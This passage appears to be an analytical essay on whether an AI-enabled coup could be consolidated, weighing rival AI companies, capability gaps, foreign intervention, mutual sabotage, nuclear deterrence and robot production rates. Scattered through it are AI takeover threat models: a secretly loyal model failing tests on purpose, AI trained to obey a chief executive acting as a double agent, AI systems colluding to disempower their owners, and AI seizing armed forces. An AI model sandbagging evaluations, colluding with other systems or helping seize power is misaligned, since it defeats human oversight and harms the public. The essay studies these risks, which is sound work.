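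If part of the lawful government had escaped, as the German cabinet did in 1920, the rival could supply it with AI agents to work as officials. The rival would probably have enough computing power. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon be running worldwide, assuming they use cheap models. One per cent of that would be nearly 20 million agents, while Myanmar's whole civil service had about one million people. The quality of the agents' work is a bigger problem. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave leading models real tasks from a research organisation, and none met the organisation's standard for employees. The agents would also need the payrolls and tax records, which might be in the capital with the usurpers.

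Supplying forces would be harder still. An AI company has no soldiers, though its models could plan operations and interpret drone footage for commanders who remained loyal. Against an automated army, the rival might do better to attack its software. In a controlled test reported by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, an open-weight model reverse-engineered security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A military command system should be much harder to attack than a browser, but the test shows that an attacker several months behind the frontier can exploit software that somebody has been slow to update.

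### How far apart the rivals are

Epoch AI, a research group, combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 points a month, so dividing the gap in points between two models by 1.2 gives a rough estimate of the gap in months.

In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared Epoch's top score of 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. This put Google about two and a half months behind. That gap is uncertain, because Epoch had earlier scored Astra at 166, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the revision was as large as the gap between the companies. Lee also found that Astra led in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software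 engineering, so a rival that is behind overall could be ahead in the skill that matters most during a coup.

Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November, five points above the old record, or about four months of progress at the usual rate. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra joined it at the top of the index later that month, so a company that looks well behind may have its next model nearly ready.

Opponents without a leading AI company on their side would have to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of these models by how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

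The lag is probably longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the best open-weight model with earlier closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The institute describes this gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. After a coup, the usurper might be one of those defenders and could use the time to repair the regime's own command systems.

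A lag measured in dates can also look much shorter than the same lag measured in points and converted to months. In May, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months.

All these figures compare models that outsiders can use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Nobody has published the gap between one company's internal models and another's. It could be close to zero or much larger than the public gap, and plotters inside one company would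 not know its size either.

### What a few months are worth

At the present rate of progress, a three-month lead would not make a usurper's AI overwhelmingly better than everyone else's. It could still matter a great deal if the usurper needed only two weeks to break into rivals' systems and disable them. The importance of the lead therefore depends on how long consolidation takes, which the four historical cases suggest is usually months or years if people outside the capital resist.

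Cotra (2026) points out in *Could a company overpower nations?* that if AI speeds up AI research, the same gap in calendar time becomes a much larger gap in capability. The table shows how large that gap would be on Epoch's index if the normal rate of 14 points a year rose threefold or tenfold.

| Lead over the nearest rival | Normal speed | Three times as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
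| 1 month | 1.2 points | 3.5 points | 12 points |
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 10.5 points | 35 points |
| 6 months | 7 points | 21 points | 70 points |

Epoch scores the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 126 and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, at 158, so a 35-point lead would be slightly larger than the gap between them. A rival that far behind could probably still publish evidence and switch off its own services, but it would have little hope of protecting a ministry's network.

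A gap of this size would take time to open. If the leader starts 3.5 points ahead and only the leader becomes ten times faster, the gap grows to 14 points after one month and 35 after three. The rival then reaches the stage at which the leader sped up, and speeds up as well. Plotters would therefore gain by waiting about three months, and anyone trying to stop them would have the best chance in the first few weeks.

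This is a very simple model. Research needs experiments, which need computers, so the leader might never get close to ten times the normal speed. But the leader could also keep pulling away if each new AI model sped up research further. Outsiders might also be slow to notice. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

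### Could one company overpower a government?

Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company with a lead of a few months around the time AI matches people at AI research would quickly develop AI vastly more powerful than its competitors'. People would then have to rely on the company's own AI to protect them from that AI.

If a company sold its AI, the police and armed forces would come to depend on it, since nothing else would be good enough to defend them. The company could train the AI to obey its chief executive, and the government's AI systems would then be double agents. Or the company could keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

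One reply is that governments can stop companies. The state has power over a company's buildings, staff and electricity, and the US export order of June 2026 made Anthropic shut off its best models. A reader called Linch commented on Cotra's article that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state.

This reply is convincing if the government acts while its forces do not depend on the company. A court order and a few hundred police officers would be enough to close a data centre in 2026, but might not be if it were defended by weapons the police had never seen, or if the company's AI ran the police's communications. The government also has to know that there is something to stop. When Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025, companies did not have to disclose what their internal models could do, and a secretly loyal model could fail tests on purpose.

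Stopping consolidation therefore depends mainly on the state noticing the lead before it becomes decisive. Cotra's second route, in which the company builds weapons, is easier to notice than selling AI to the government, because factories and test sites are hard to hide while AI sales look like ordinary business.

Keeping several companies level would be another way to prevent such a lead. But Cotra warns that a closer race leaves less time to make AI safe, and that a government would find it difficult to keep the companies level. She prefers two rules instead. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, and train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls that stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. A third party would have to check that they follow both rules.

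The first rule would narrow the gap between public and internal models, but many of the employees who spoke to Mills no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released. The rule might also fail during a coup, because rivals who bought access would be using the model on the seller's computers, and the seller could cut them off. To keep using it, they would need their own copy. Wider copying is also risky, as GLM-5.3 illustrates. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past that model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

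### Seizing the rivals' computers

A president who breaks with the constitution is in a much stronger position against AI companies than another company would be, because the president could take over their data centres without having better AI than theirs. In February 2026 the US secretary of war threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. By Epoch's count, 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, so an American president could take over most of it without acting abroad.

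Seizing every site at once would be difficult. If two rivals had ten data centres each, and troops had an independent 95 per cent chance of securing each one in the first hour, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one remained under the rivals' control. But a single surviving site would have only a twentieth of the rivals' combined computing power, and the president could cut off its electricity the next day.

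The companies' engineers could also make the seizure less useful by deleting the models or refusing to give up the passwords. The president would still gain a great many computers and could run other models on them. To protect their own AI, the companies would need copies somewhere out of reach, perhaps in another country, and enough computers there to run them.

Open-weight models would be almost impossible to confiscate, because copies are spread around the world, but people without data centres could run only the smaller ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match frontier models within a year. Domestic opponents would therefore be up to a year behind the regime and could run far fewer copies. They could probably still use AI to organise, plan sabotage or run a small clinic, but not to replace a ministry.

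A ruler might also remove the rivals lawfully before a coup. Davidson and colleagues think that if the government merged competing AI projects, the merged project could have a lead of many years. A leading company could extend its lead by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them. Linch, who expects nationalisation, concedes that it would bring a risk of concentrated power. Nationalisation would protect against a coup by a company but make an executive coup easier.

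### Rivals who would rather make a deal

A company that could resist might choose not to. Suppose two companies each have a 30 per cent chance of defeating the usurper alone and an 80 per cent chance together. For each company, successful resistance is worth 1, failed resistance is worth −2, and giving in without a reward is worth 0. Resisting alone is then worth −1.1 and resisting together is worth 0.4, so each company should resist only if it is at least 73 per cent sure that the other will.

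If the usurper offers each company a share of power worth 0.2, the confidence each needs that the other will resist rises to 87 per cent. An offer worth more than 0.4 would buy off both, even if each were certain that the other would resist. The companies face the same coordination game as officers in an ordinary coup. Two company heads can telephone each other, which hundreds of officers cannot safely do. But the companies are competitors, and each may gain from the other's trouble, as OpenAI did when the Pentagon dropped Claude.

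The companies should also ask whether the usurper would keep a promise to share power. In the model by Acemoglu and his co-authors, that depends on the balance of power between them. If the usurper has a power of 5 and the two companies have 4 and 3, the company with 4 should refuse to help destroy the one with 3, because it would then be alone with a stronger partner. All three could share power stably, since the usurper is weaker than the two companies combined. If faster research raised the usurper's power to 8, the usurper could eliminate both companies. A power-sharing deal would therefore be safest when AI progress was slow or all the members shared their advances.

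AI systems might also cooperate against the people who own them. Cotra raises the possibility that the systems running the American and Chinese militaries might work together to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed. The same could happen with two companies' systems in one country. A rival's AI would then not protect against the usurper's, and neither human group would end up in charge.

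### Restoration, contest or junta

Rivals prevent consolidation only if they use their AI on behalf of someone other than themselves. A company that helps an escaped cabinet pay its soldiers, protects the courts' networks and then hands back control has stopped the coup. Cotra's second rule would help, because the company's own head would find it harder to turn AI that obeyed the law into a private army after the victory. Without such a restraint, the public would have to trust whoever defeated the usurper not to seize power themselves.

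A rival that resists for its own benefit, or is too weak to win, would start a contest for power. Each side might hold some data centres, some provinces and part of the army. The single-step claim would then be false, because the usurper would still have to consolidate power, perhaps for years as in Myanmar. But one side could still end up entrenched, and the fighting might destroy the courts and legislatures that could have restored lawful government.

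Consolidation would be quicker if the usurper and the rivals formed a junta. They could agree to divide power a day after the seizure, so consolidation would require only a negotiation among a few people. No member would be individually entrenched, because the others could still unseat them. The group as a whole might be entrenched if nobody outside it had comparable AI and it was safe from foreign states.

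The rivals could also agree beforehand to seize power together, leaving no competing holder of frontier AI in the country. In late 2026 such a plot would have to include the heads of about three companies. It would probably also need many of their employees to stay silent, since AI has not yet replaced all the researchers who might notice.

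## Whether foreign states could stop consolidation

Even if everyone in a country who had frontier AI joined the plot, foreign governments would be outside it. They might help defeat the new ruler inside the country, which would stop consolidation. Or they might leave the ruler alone and survive as independent powers that could defeat or outcompete the regime later, which would prevent entrenchment. The single-step claim is true only if foreign states do neither. Foreign states did not stop Soviet leaders from controlling their own territory for about seventy years, but the Soviet Union lost a long competition with them.

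### What outsiders can do to a new ruler

Other states can refuse to recognise the new rulers. A recognised government can usually draw on the country's money abroad, sign loans and treaties, and invite foreign troops in. Withholding recognition can keep these powers with the overthrown government if some of its members are still free to use them.

Sanctions cut new rulers off from foreign trade and finance. They work partly by leaving rulers less money to pay supporters, so they would do less damage to a ruler who had replaced those supporters with AI. Such a ruler would probably fear an embargo on chips and spare parts more than a freeze on bank accounts.

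Foreign states can also send resisters money, weapons and intelligence. This aid matters a great deal, as China showed in Myanmar when it cut off the rebels' main supply of weapons. In an AI-enabled coup, a friendly state could lend its data centres to an escaped cabinet, and the plotters' troops could not occupy them.

Sabotage might be more effective against an automated state than against an ordinary one. In 1920 it took millions of strikers to stop the German government from functioning. A cyberattack on the data centres that ran a usurper's ministries and army could have a similar effect, at least until the usurper restored the software from copies elsewhere.

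Armed intervention, the most forceful option, can come within hours of a coup or years later. Tanzanian troops drove Idi Amin out of Uganda eight years after his coup.

### Benin, December 2025

On 7 December 2025, soldiers attacked President Patrice Talon's house in Cotonou, Benin, and later announced on state television that they had removed him. Talon's government was still functioning and asked Nigeria for "exceptional and immediate provision of air support" (Eboh 2025, *Nigeria Senate approves Tinubu’s troop deployment to Benin Republic after coup bid*). Nigerian jets struck the plotters' positions the same day. The West African bloc ECOWAS announced a force from Ghana, Ivory Coast, Nigeria and Sierra Leone (DW 2025, *Benin*). Four days later, about 200 foreign soldiers were in the country, and the head of Benin's republican guard said that French special forces had also helped (SpaceWar).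 The authorities arrested at least 14 alleged plotters, but the suspected leader, Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri, escaped (International IDEA 2025, *Government foils coup attempt amid election preparations*).

Accounts differ on how much foreign help mattered. Benin's foreign minister said the coup was "already a failure" when his government asked for help, because its own troops had pushed the attackers back, according to The Standard's *200 W.African troops aiding Benin in post-coup 'clean-up'*. Jamestown Foundation's *Benin Coup Plot Tests Cross-Border Counterterrorism Readiness* credits Nigerian air support with keeping the plotters from taking the main airport and other key sites. The minister had an incentive to praise his own army, but even if he was right, jets over Cotonou would have given undecided officers another reason to expect the coup to fail.

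Either way, the intervention helped to defeat a seizure that was still in progress. ECOWAS has been much less successful once plotters were in control. In *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria*, Obasi lists five countries where it has failed to stop or reverse military takeovers since 2020: Burkina Faso, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Mali and Niger. In Niger in 2023, Nigeria's President Bola Tinubu led an effort to dislodge the new rulers, but it failed because of divisions at home and in the region. Nigeria did help to restore the president of São Tomé and Príncipe after soldiers toppled him in 2003, according to DW, but that is a very small island country.

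Nigeria also had unusually good reasons to act in Benin. The two countries share a border, cooperate against jihadists and had signed a trade agreement in June. Tinubu also wanted to repair his standing after the failure in Niger. The Nigerian Senate approved the deployment two days after the air strikes, so if the government had waited for approval, it would have acted after the most important hours.

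### Why a nuclear power is different

Nigeria could bomb the plotters in Benin with little fear of retaliation. Nobody could do the same to plotters in Washington or Beijing, because they might control nuclear weapons, and foreign governments might not know on the first day whether they did. In an executive coup, there may also be no lawful government to request foreign help, since the head of government is leading the plot.

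In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power, yet have had little success in coercing it on issues it cares about. Once a state has nuclear weapons, he said, contests depend less on which side is richer or better armed and more on which will accept the higher risk of nuclear war. A regime fighting for its survival will accept a very high risk. He also described the record of sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns against nuclear-armed states as "extremely mixed, to put it very generously".

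Plotters who take over a nuclear state immediately acquire the means to deter an invasion, provided that they control the people and systems that operate the weapons. They do not need to develop AI that can defeat foreign armies, which supports the single-step claim.

But deterring invasion is only part of entrenchment. Nuclear weapons do not stop other states from sheltering an exiled government or quietly supplying rebels. They also would not protect the regime if a foreign rival later developed AI that made them useless. A usurper in a nuclear state could therefore be safe for now but still at risk over the next twenty years.

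### Mutual sabotage

If foreign states cannot safely intervene after a coup in a nuclear power, they could try to stop anyone there from gaining such powerful AI in the first place. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a way to do this in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain such control before it succeeds, and the threat of sabotage to discourage everyone from trying. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

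Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence, because it threatens to wreck a project before its owners can use it rather than to punish an attack afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states could carry out this threat because advanced AI needs data centres so large and hot that they are hard to hide underground, security at most AI companies is poor, and rivals could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to start with mild interference and make clear what would lead to something worse. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with no people involved.

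Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a fully automated research programme is a clear enough line, and that some vagueness can help to deter rivals. For example, the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. David Abecassis thinks that automated AI research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it would take months or years.

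A rival also has to know that the line has been crossed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states cannot observe one another's progress as reliably as MAIM requires. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spying on rivals is already the job of intelligence agencies, and that governments could later agree to inspect one another's data centres. Spies can probably find a big data centre, but it is much harder to learn from outside whether the AI in it is doing research on its own.

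The most serious problem with threatening sabotage is credibility. In 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so a Chinese attack on American AI could lead to nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. But this doesn't explain why a state would accept the risk of nuclear war, even if it felt entitled to attack.

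MAIM would also fail to prevent many coups. It is meant to stop AI projects that threaten other states, and a president who automates the army with ordinary commercial models might never start an intelligence recursion. A company head who secretly used automated research to pull ahead of everyone would trigger it if foreign spies noticed. A foreign cyberattack might then prevent a coup by accident, but it might also give a government a good excuse to put all the country's AI under military guard, which would help an executive coup.

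### Whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

As long as several states have a second-strike capability, meaning they can answer a nuclear attack with one of their own, none of them can dominate the rest by force. An attacker could remove this capability by destroying every enemy nuclear weapon at once, disabling the systems that pass on the order to fire, or intercepting whatever the enemy launched.

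*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike is worthwhile. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can retaliate, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the loss from the attempt itself. The strike is worthwhile only if the value of victory exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. The table shows this threshold when *D* is 100 and *I* is 1.

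| Chance that the first strike succeeds | What victory must be worth |
|---|---|
| 50% | 102 |
| 90% | 12.2 |
| 99% | 2.0 |
| 99.9% | 1.1 |

AI could therefore make a first strike much more tempting without making it certain to work, because every part of the strike has to succeed. If an enemy has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each, the chance of sinking all ten is about 60 per cent. To reach 99 per cent overall, the attacker needs about 99.9 per cent for each. Winter-Levy noted that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

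Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and their engines are quieter than the noise of the ocean. AI might pick out faint traces by combining sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images. Winter-Levy doubts this will be enough, because the search area is tens of millions of square miles and the country operating the submarines can jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. He cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years.

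Russia and China also keep missiles on large trucks. AI is well suited to finding them, since armies already have more satellite images than analysts can look at. Both countries can respond with netting, decoys and tunnels, which do not require good AI. But CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* judges that China's truck-based force is significantly less likely to survive an attack than policymakers might expect.

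To intercept missiles, a defender has half an hour to track perhaps hundreds of objects flying at twenty times the speed of sound and tell real warheads from decoys. Winter-Levy said the United States may spend about $3.5 trillion over twenty years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

AI may be most likely to help an attacker by disrupting command, because that depends on hacking, which AI already does well. Winter-Levy called this the area of greatest uncertainty. But attackers cannot rehearse on the real networks without alarming the enemy, and retaliation may not depend on those networks. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

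By contrast, Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that cost, rather than physics, has kept nuclear states safe from a first strike. If AI did most of the design and paperwork, the leading country could afford many radar and laser satellites to spot submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. He estimates that by the mid-2030s its military hardware might cost a tenth as much to develop and build. Its rivals would not have these savings, so each new missile could cost them more to build than it cost the leader to defeat.

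A tenfold saving looks optimistic on Pimpale's own figures. Research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending at the two rocket companies he examines. If AI did all that work for nothing and production costs stayed the same, total costs would fall to between 31 and 51 per cent of their former level. To reach a tenth, production costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale expects some of that fall, because parts are expensive partly due to their design and testing. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so even a tenfold saving on the interceptor would only make them equally expensive.

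Speed could matter more than cost, because if AI made ten years' progress in submarine detection in one, a country could lose its protection before it could build anything new. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first Columbia-class submarine, which the United States began building in 2020, will not be ready until 2031, and that the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast AI progress might open such periods of weakness, but they expect institutions to slow the attacker down too. A president would have to trust an untested AI system to have found every weapon, then launch hundreds of warheads on that basis.

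A recent usurper might be more willing to gamble than an elected president, and fewer officials would be there to object. But the satellites and interceptors would take years to build, and other countries would see them being built. A ruler would have them on the day of the seizure only if the previous government had already built them. Better analysis of existing intelligence could arrive much sooner, and Winter-Levy warned that other states might not notice it.

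Foreign states might also react to a danger that did not exist. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report James Fearon's view that countermeasures could thwart a first strike even by superintelligent AI. They add that unjustified fears could still make states quick to fire in a crisis. A coup in a leading AI country would be such a crisis. Foreign governments would face a ruthless new regime without knowing how advanced its AI was, which might frighten some into making a deal and others into attacking early.

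### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A ruler might not need to defeat other countries if their economies became too small to matter. Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) and describes his conclusions as tentative.

When two economies grow at the same steady percentage rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Davidson thinks AI could change this by letting economies turn output into more labour, as chips and robots, which would then produce more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got bigger. His illustration uses the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the starting size of the economy and *k* sets the pace. Suppose a leading country starts with 60 per cent of world output, and *k* is set so that its output would become infinite after twenty years. (No real economy could do this, so the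 equation must fail before then.) The leader's share would be 67 per cent after ten years and 86 per cent after eighteen, and would pass 98 per cent in the last few months.

The leader needs more than half of world output at the start, because otherwise the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could raise its share to about 70 per cent if it did for the United States what the industrial revolution did for Britain, whose share of the world economy grew eightfold.

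Cutting off trade would also do economic damage, since no country can make everything it needs. American chip production, for example, depends on machines made by the Dutch firm ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, but the leader would soon recover if growth were fast enough.

Davidson takes more seriously the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. They could hack its companies, take its robots apart, or train their own models on the output of its AI. American firms would also want to sell AI to the rest of the world, where most factories and workers are. An American system might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. He concludes that the leader could probably outgrow everyone else, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to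 stop copying.

A free country would find that effort difficult and unattractive. Davidson points out that a coup could make it much easier, because a small group with obedient AI running the government and the economy could forbid the sales. A reader commenting on the forum version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, adds that leaks would also become rare once no human employees knew the secrets, and that foreign states would then have to rely on a physical attack or a very strong trade embargo.

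So a national coup could be the start of world domination, but progress would be slow even on Davidson's assumptions. The growth in the example takes most of twenty years, and even if it were much faster, the new rulers would still have to build a great deal after they took power. Other countries would see this happening. Davidson deliberately leaves out whether they would use force to stop it, but they would have the strongest reasons to do so while they were still large enough to succeed.

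Space might make such a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest could stay ahead even after others had caught up in technology. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of the world economy could claim much more than 60 per cent of the resources in space.

### Whether a national coup would end the international race

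People discussing Davidson and colleagues' work online have disagreed about whether foreign states could stop consolidation. One commenter argued that AI able to take over a country like the United States must already be extremely capable. If that country also had a large lead, its new rulers could soon defeat foreign competitors, and having overthrown their own government, they would probably be willing to try. Another commenter replied that a coup ends competition only inside one country, so the international race might go on just as recklessly. The first commenter accepted that the argument fails if that race is close.

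An AI that carries out a coup could be disloyal to the people who ordered it, even though it handed them power. It could have its own reasons to keep them in office for a while, for example because foreign governments would rather deal with a human leader. Other states could then reach an agreement with the new ruler and find that the ruler had no power to keep it.

How close the race is depends partly on computing power. By Epoch AI's count, the United States has gained 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022. Even if China had gained the other 28 per cent, the American gain would be about 2.6 times as large. Other countries have bought chips too, so the gap with China must be wider.

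The gap in model capabilities is smaller. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was about six months behind from 2022 to 2025, and the best Chinese open-weight model is now about three months behind the public frontier. If AI took over AI research, the country with more chips could run more copies of its models as researchers and widen the gap. Stealing a model could close it again, since the model would work as well in China as in the United States, though China could run fewer copies.

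On these figures, a group that took over the United States in late 2026 would have more computing power than any foreign rival. It would also face a nuclear-armed China whose AI was a few months behind the group's. China could not easily remove the group, but the group would have to keep competing to be safe, because it could not easily stop China from developing better AI later.

The two governments could also agree to leave each other alone, which might entrench a usurper who did not dominate the world. The agreement would last only while neither side expected to gain much by breaking it. Each would want to be sure the other was not secretly building a decisive lead, so even a ruler who no longer answered to anybody at home might have to let foreign inspectors into the country's data centres.

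## How fast robots, factories and chips could be supplied

The satellites and interceptors that might protect a usurper from foreign states would take years to build, and the machines needed to control the usurper's own country might too. A company can copy an AI model in minutes, but somebody has to build every robot, chip and power station. If a new ruler has to wait for an automated army and workforce, consolidation cannot finish on the day of the seizure, however capable the AI is.

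### Why hard power is difficult to seize

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that AI would find it much harder to overthrow a government by force than many people in AI safety suppose. Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, thinks AI would have to take over the armed forces' weapons, build its own, or get the armed forces not to fight.

His company alone had about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. People guard and operate such equipment, and most of it is offline. Even the military's drones mostly have pilots, and crews have to switch them on by hand or load them onto catapults. The military would have to replace much of its equipment before it could hand such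 a force over to AI, and it replaces equipment slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used floppy disks from the 1970s until 2019.

Steckler accepts that AI might overcome any one obstacle but thinks it unlikely to overcome them all. If a takeover needed five developments, each with an independent 50 per cent chance, the chance of all five would be about 3 per cent. The developments are probably not independent, though, because AI that could design much better weapons would probably also be good at running factories and persuading officials to buy the weapons.

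Steckler's argument is weaker against coups, because it concerns AI that acts against every human authority. A president planning an executive coup already commands the helicopters. The president's AI needs no ambitions of its own, and the president can arm it deliberately, so it doesn't depend on anyone's carelessness to get weapons. Coups have also usually succeeded by getting other forces not to fight.

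Armed forces may also change faster when they feel threatened. Cotra suggests that police might need their own drones if intelligent drones could hunt down anyone anywhere. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, makers of small piloted attack drones grew from artisan workshops to producing more than two million drones a year. However, those drones reinforced a human army rather than replacing it.

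Steckler's obstacles therefore do little to protect a capital, which someone might take with a few hundred machines. They matter much more in the rest of the country, where a new ruler would need far more.

### How large a force it takes to hold a country

A common rule of thumb for keeping order is 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. It comes from a 1995 paper by Quinlivan. *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* compared the numbers of police and soldiers that governments had used in different places. The United States had about 2.3 police officers per 1,000 people in ordinary times. India had 5.7 police and soldiers per 1,000 in Punjab during a campaign against Sikh militants, and Britain had about 20 in both Malaya and Northern Ireland. Quinlivan reasoned that such forces mainly protect and control the population, so their size should depend on the number of inhabitants,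 not the number of rebels. For a country of 340 million people, about the population of the United States, 20 per 1,000 would be 6.8 million personnel.

Quinlivan called these cases "suggestive rather than definitive", and not all of them succeeded. Later writers treated the figure as a requirement. Small Wars Journal, for instance, describes Quinlivan as concluding that success required 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants. McGrath examined seven military operations in *Troop Density* and found that the standard rested on some questionable assumptions.

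The Dupuy Institute analysed 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations and found that outcomes closely followed the ratio of government forces to insurgents. Governments with more than ten times as many fighters as the insurgents nearly always won. If 50,000 people took up arms, as in the Ruhr in 1920, a ruler would need 500,000 machines by this measure instead of 6.8 million. Quinlivan rejects such ratios and quotes an earlier writer on Malaya who called them "a dangerous illusion". The Dupuy Institute has much more data than Quinlivan, but some insurgencies may have stayed small because there were already soldiers in every town, so a high ratio may be partly a result of the government's success rather than its cause.

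### How long the machines would take to build

If the stock of machines doubles in time *T*, a ruler who starts with *N*₀ machines and needs *N* must wait *T* × log₂(*N*/*N*₀). Going from 100,000 machines to 6.8 million requires about 6.1 doublings, which take about six years if each takes a year and about one year if each takes two months.

The table applies the formula to Quinlivan's historical densities, starting from 100,000 machines and assuming that one machine replaces one person.

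| Density of security forces | Machines for 340 million people | Wait at one-year doublings | Wait at two-month doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US policing (2.3 per 1,000) | 782,000 | 3.0 years | 6 months |
| Punjab (5.7 per 1,000) | 1.9 million | 4.3 years | 9 months |
| Malaya and Northern Ireland (20 per 1,000) | 6.8 million | 6.1 years | 12 months |

A starting stock of 100,000 robots is close to what the world now makes in a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots and 81,000 four-legged ones in 2025. Most of the humanoids could do little useful work, and no single group owned all these machines. A group that started with a tenth of them would need another 3.3 doublings.

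Drones are far more plentiful, with about 16 million made worldwide in 2025. They cannot search houses or guard prisoners, but a ruler who could hold a country with drones alone might hardly have to wait.

Output of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months, and output of four-legged robots every ten months. If a ruler started with the world's 2025 output of humanoids and that stock kept doubling every six months, it would reach 6.8 million in 4.4 years. With four-legged robots, it would take 5.3 years. Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend because it started from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

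Wartime production gives some idea of how fast output might grow in an emergency. American tank output grew about 4.5-fold a year in the Second World War, doubling every five or six months. At that rate, going from 100,000 machines to 6.8 million would take 2.8 years. Output that doubled every two months would grow 64-fold in a year, far faster than any wartime surge Denain and Rivière list.

One robot might also do the work of several people. A robot that never stopped would work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for a person, so 1.6 million robots could in theory cover the shifts of 6.8 million people. That would cut the number of doublings from about six to four. Real robots, however, would need time for charging and repairs.

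### Factories and the people in them

Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots suddenly became so useful at the end of 2027 that demand was almost unlimited. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though American companies could convert car plants in six to ten months. Precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into force at a robot's joints, would be the scarcest parts. Current reducer production is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, so 6.8 million would take almost 14 years at that rate. In a surge, production might grow 10- to 30-fold.

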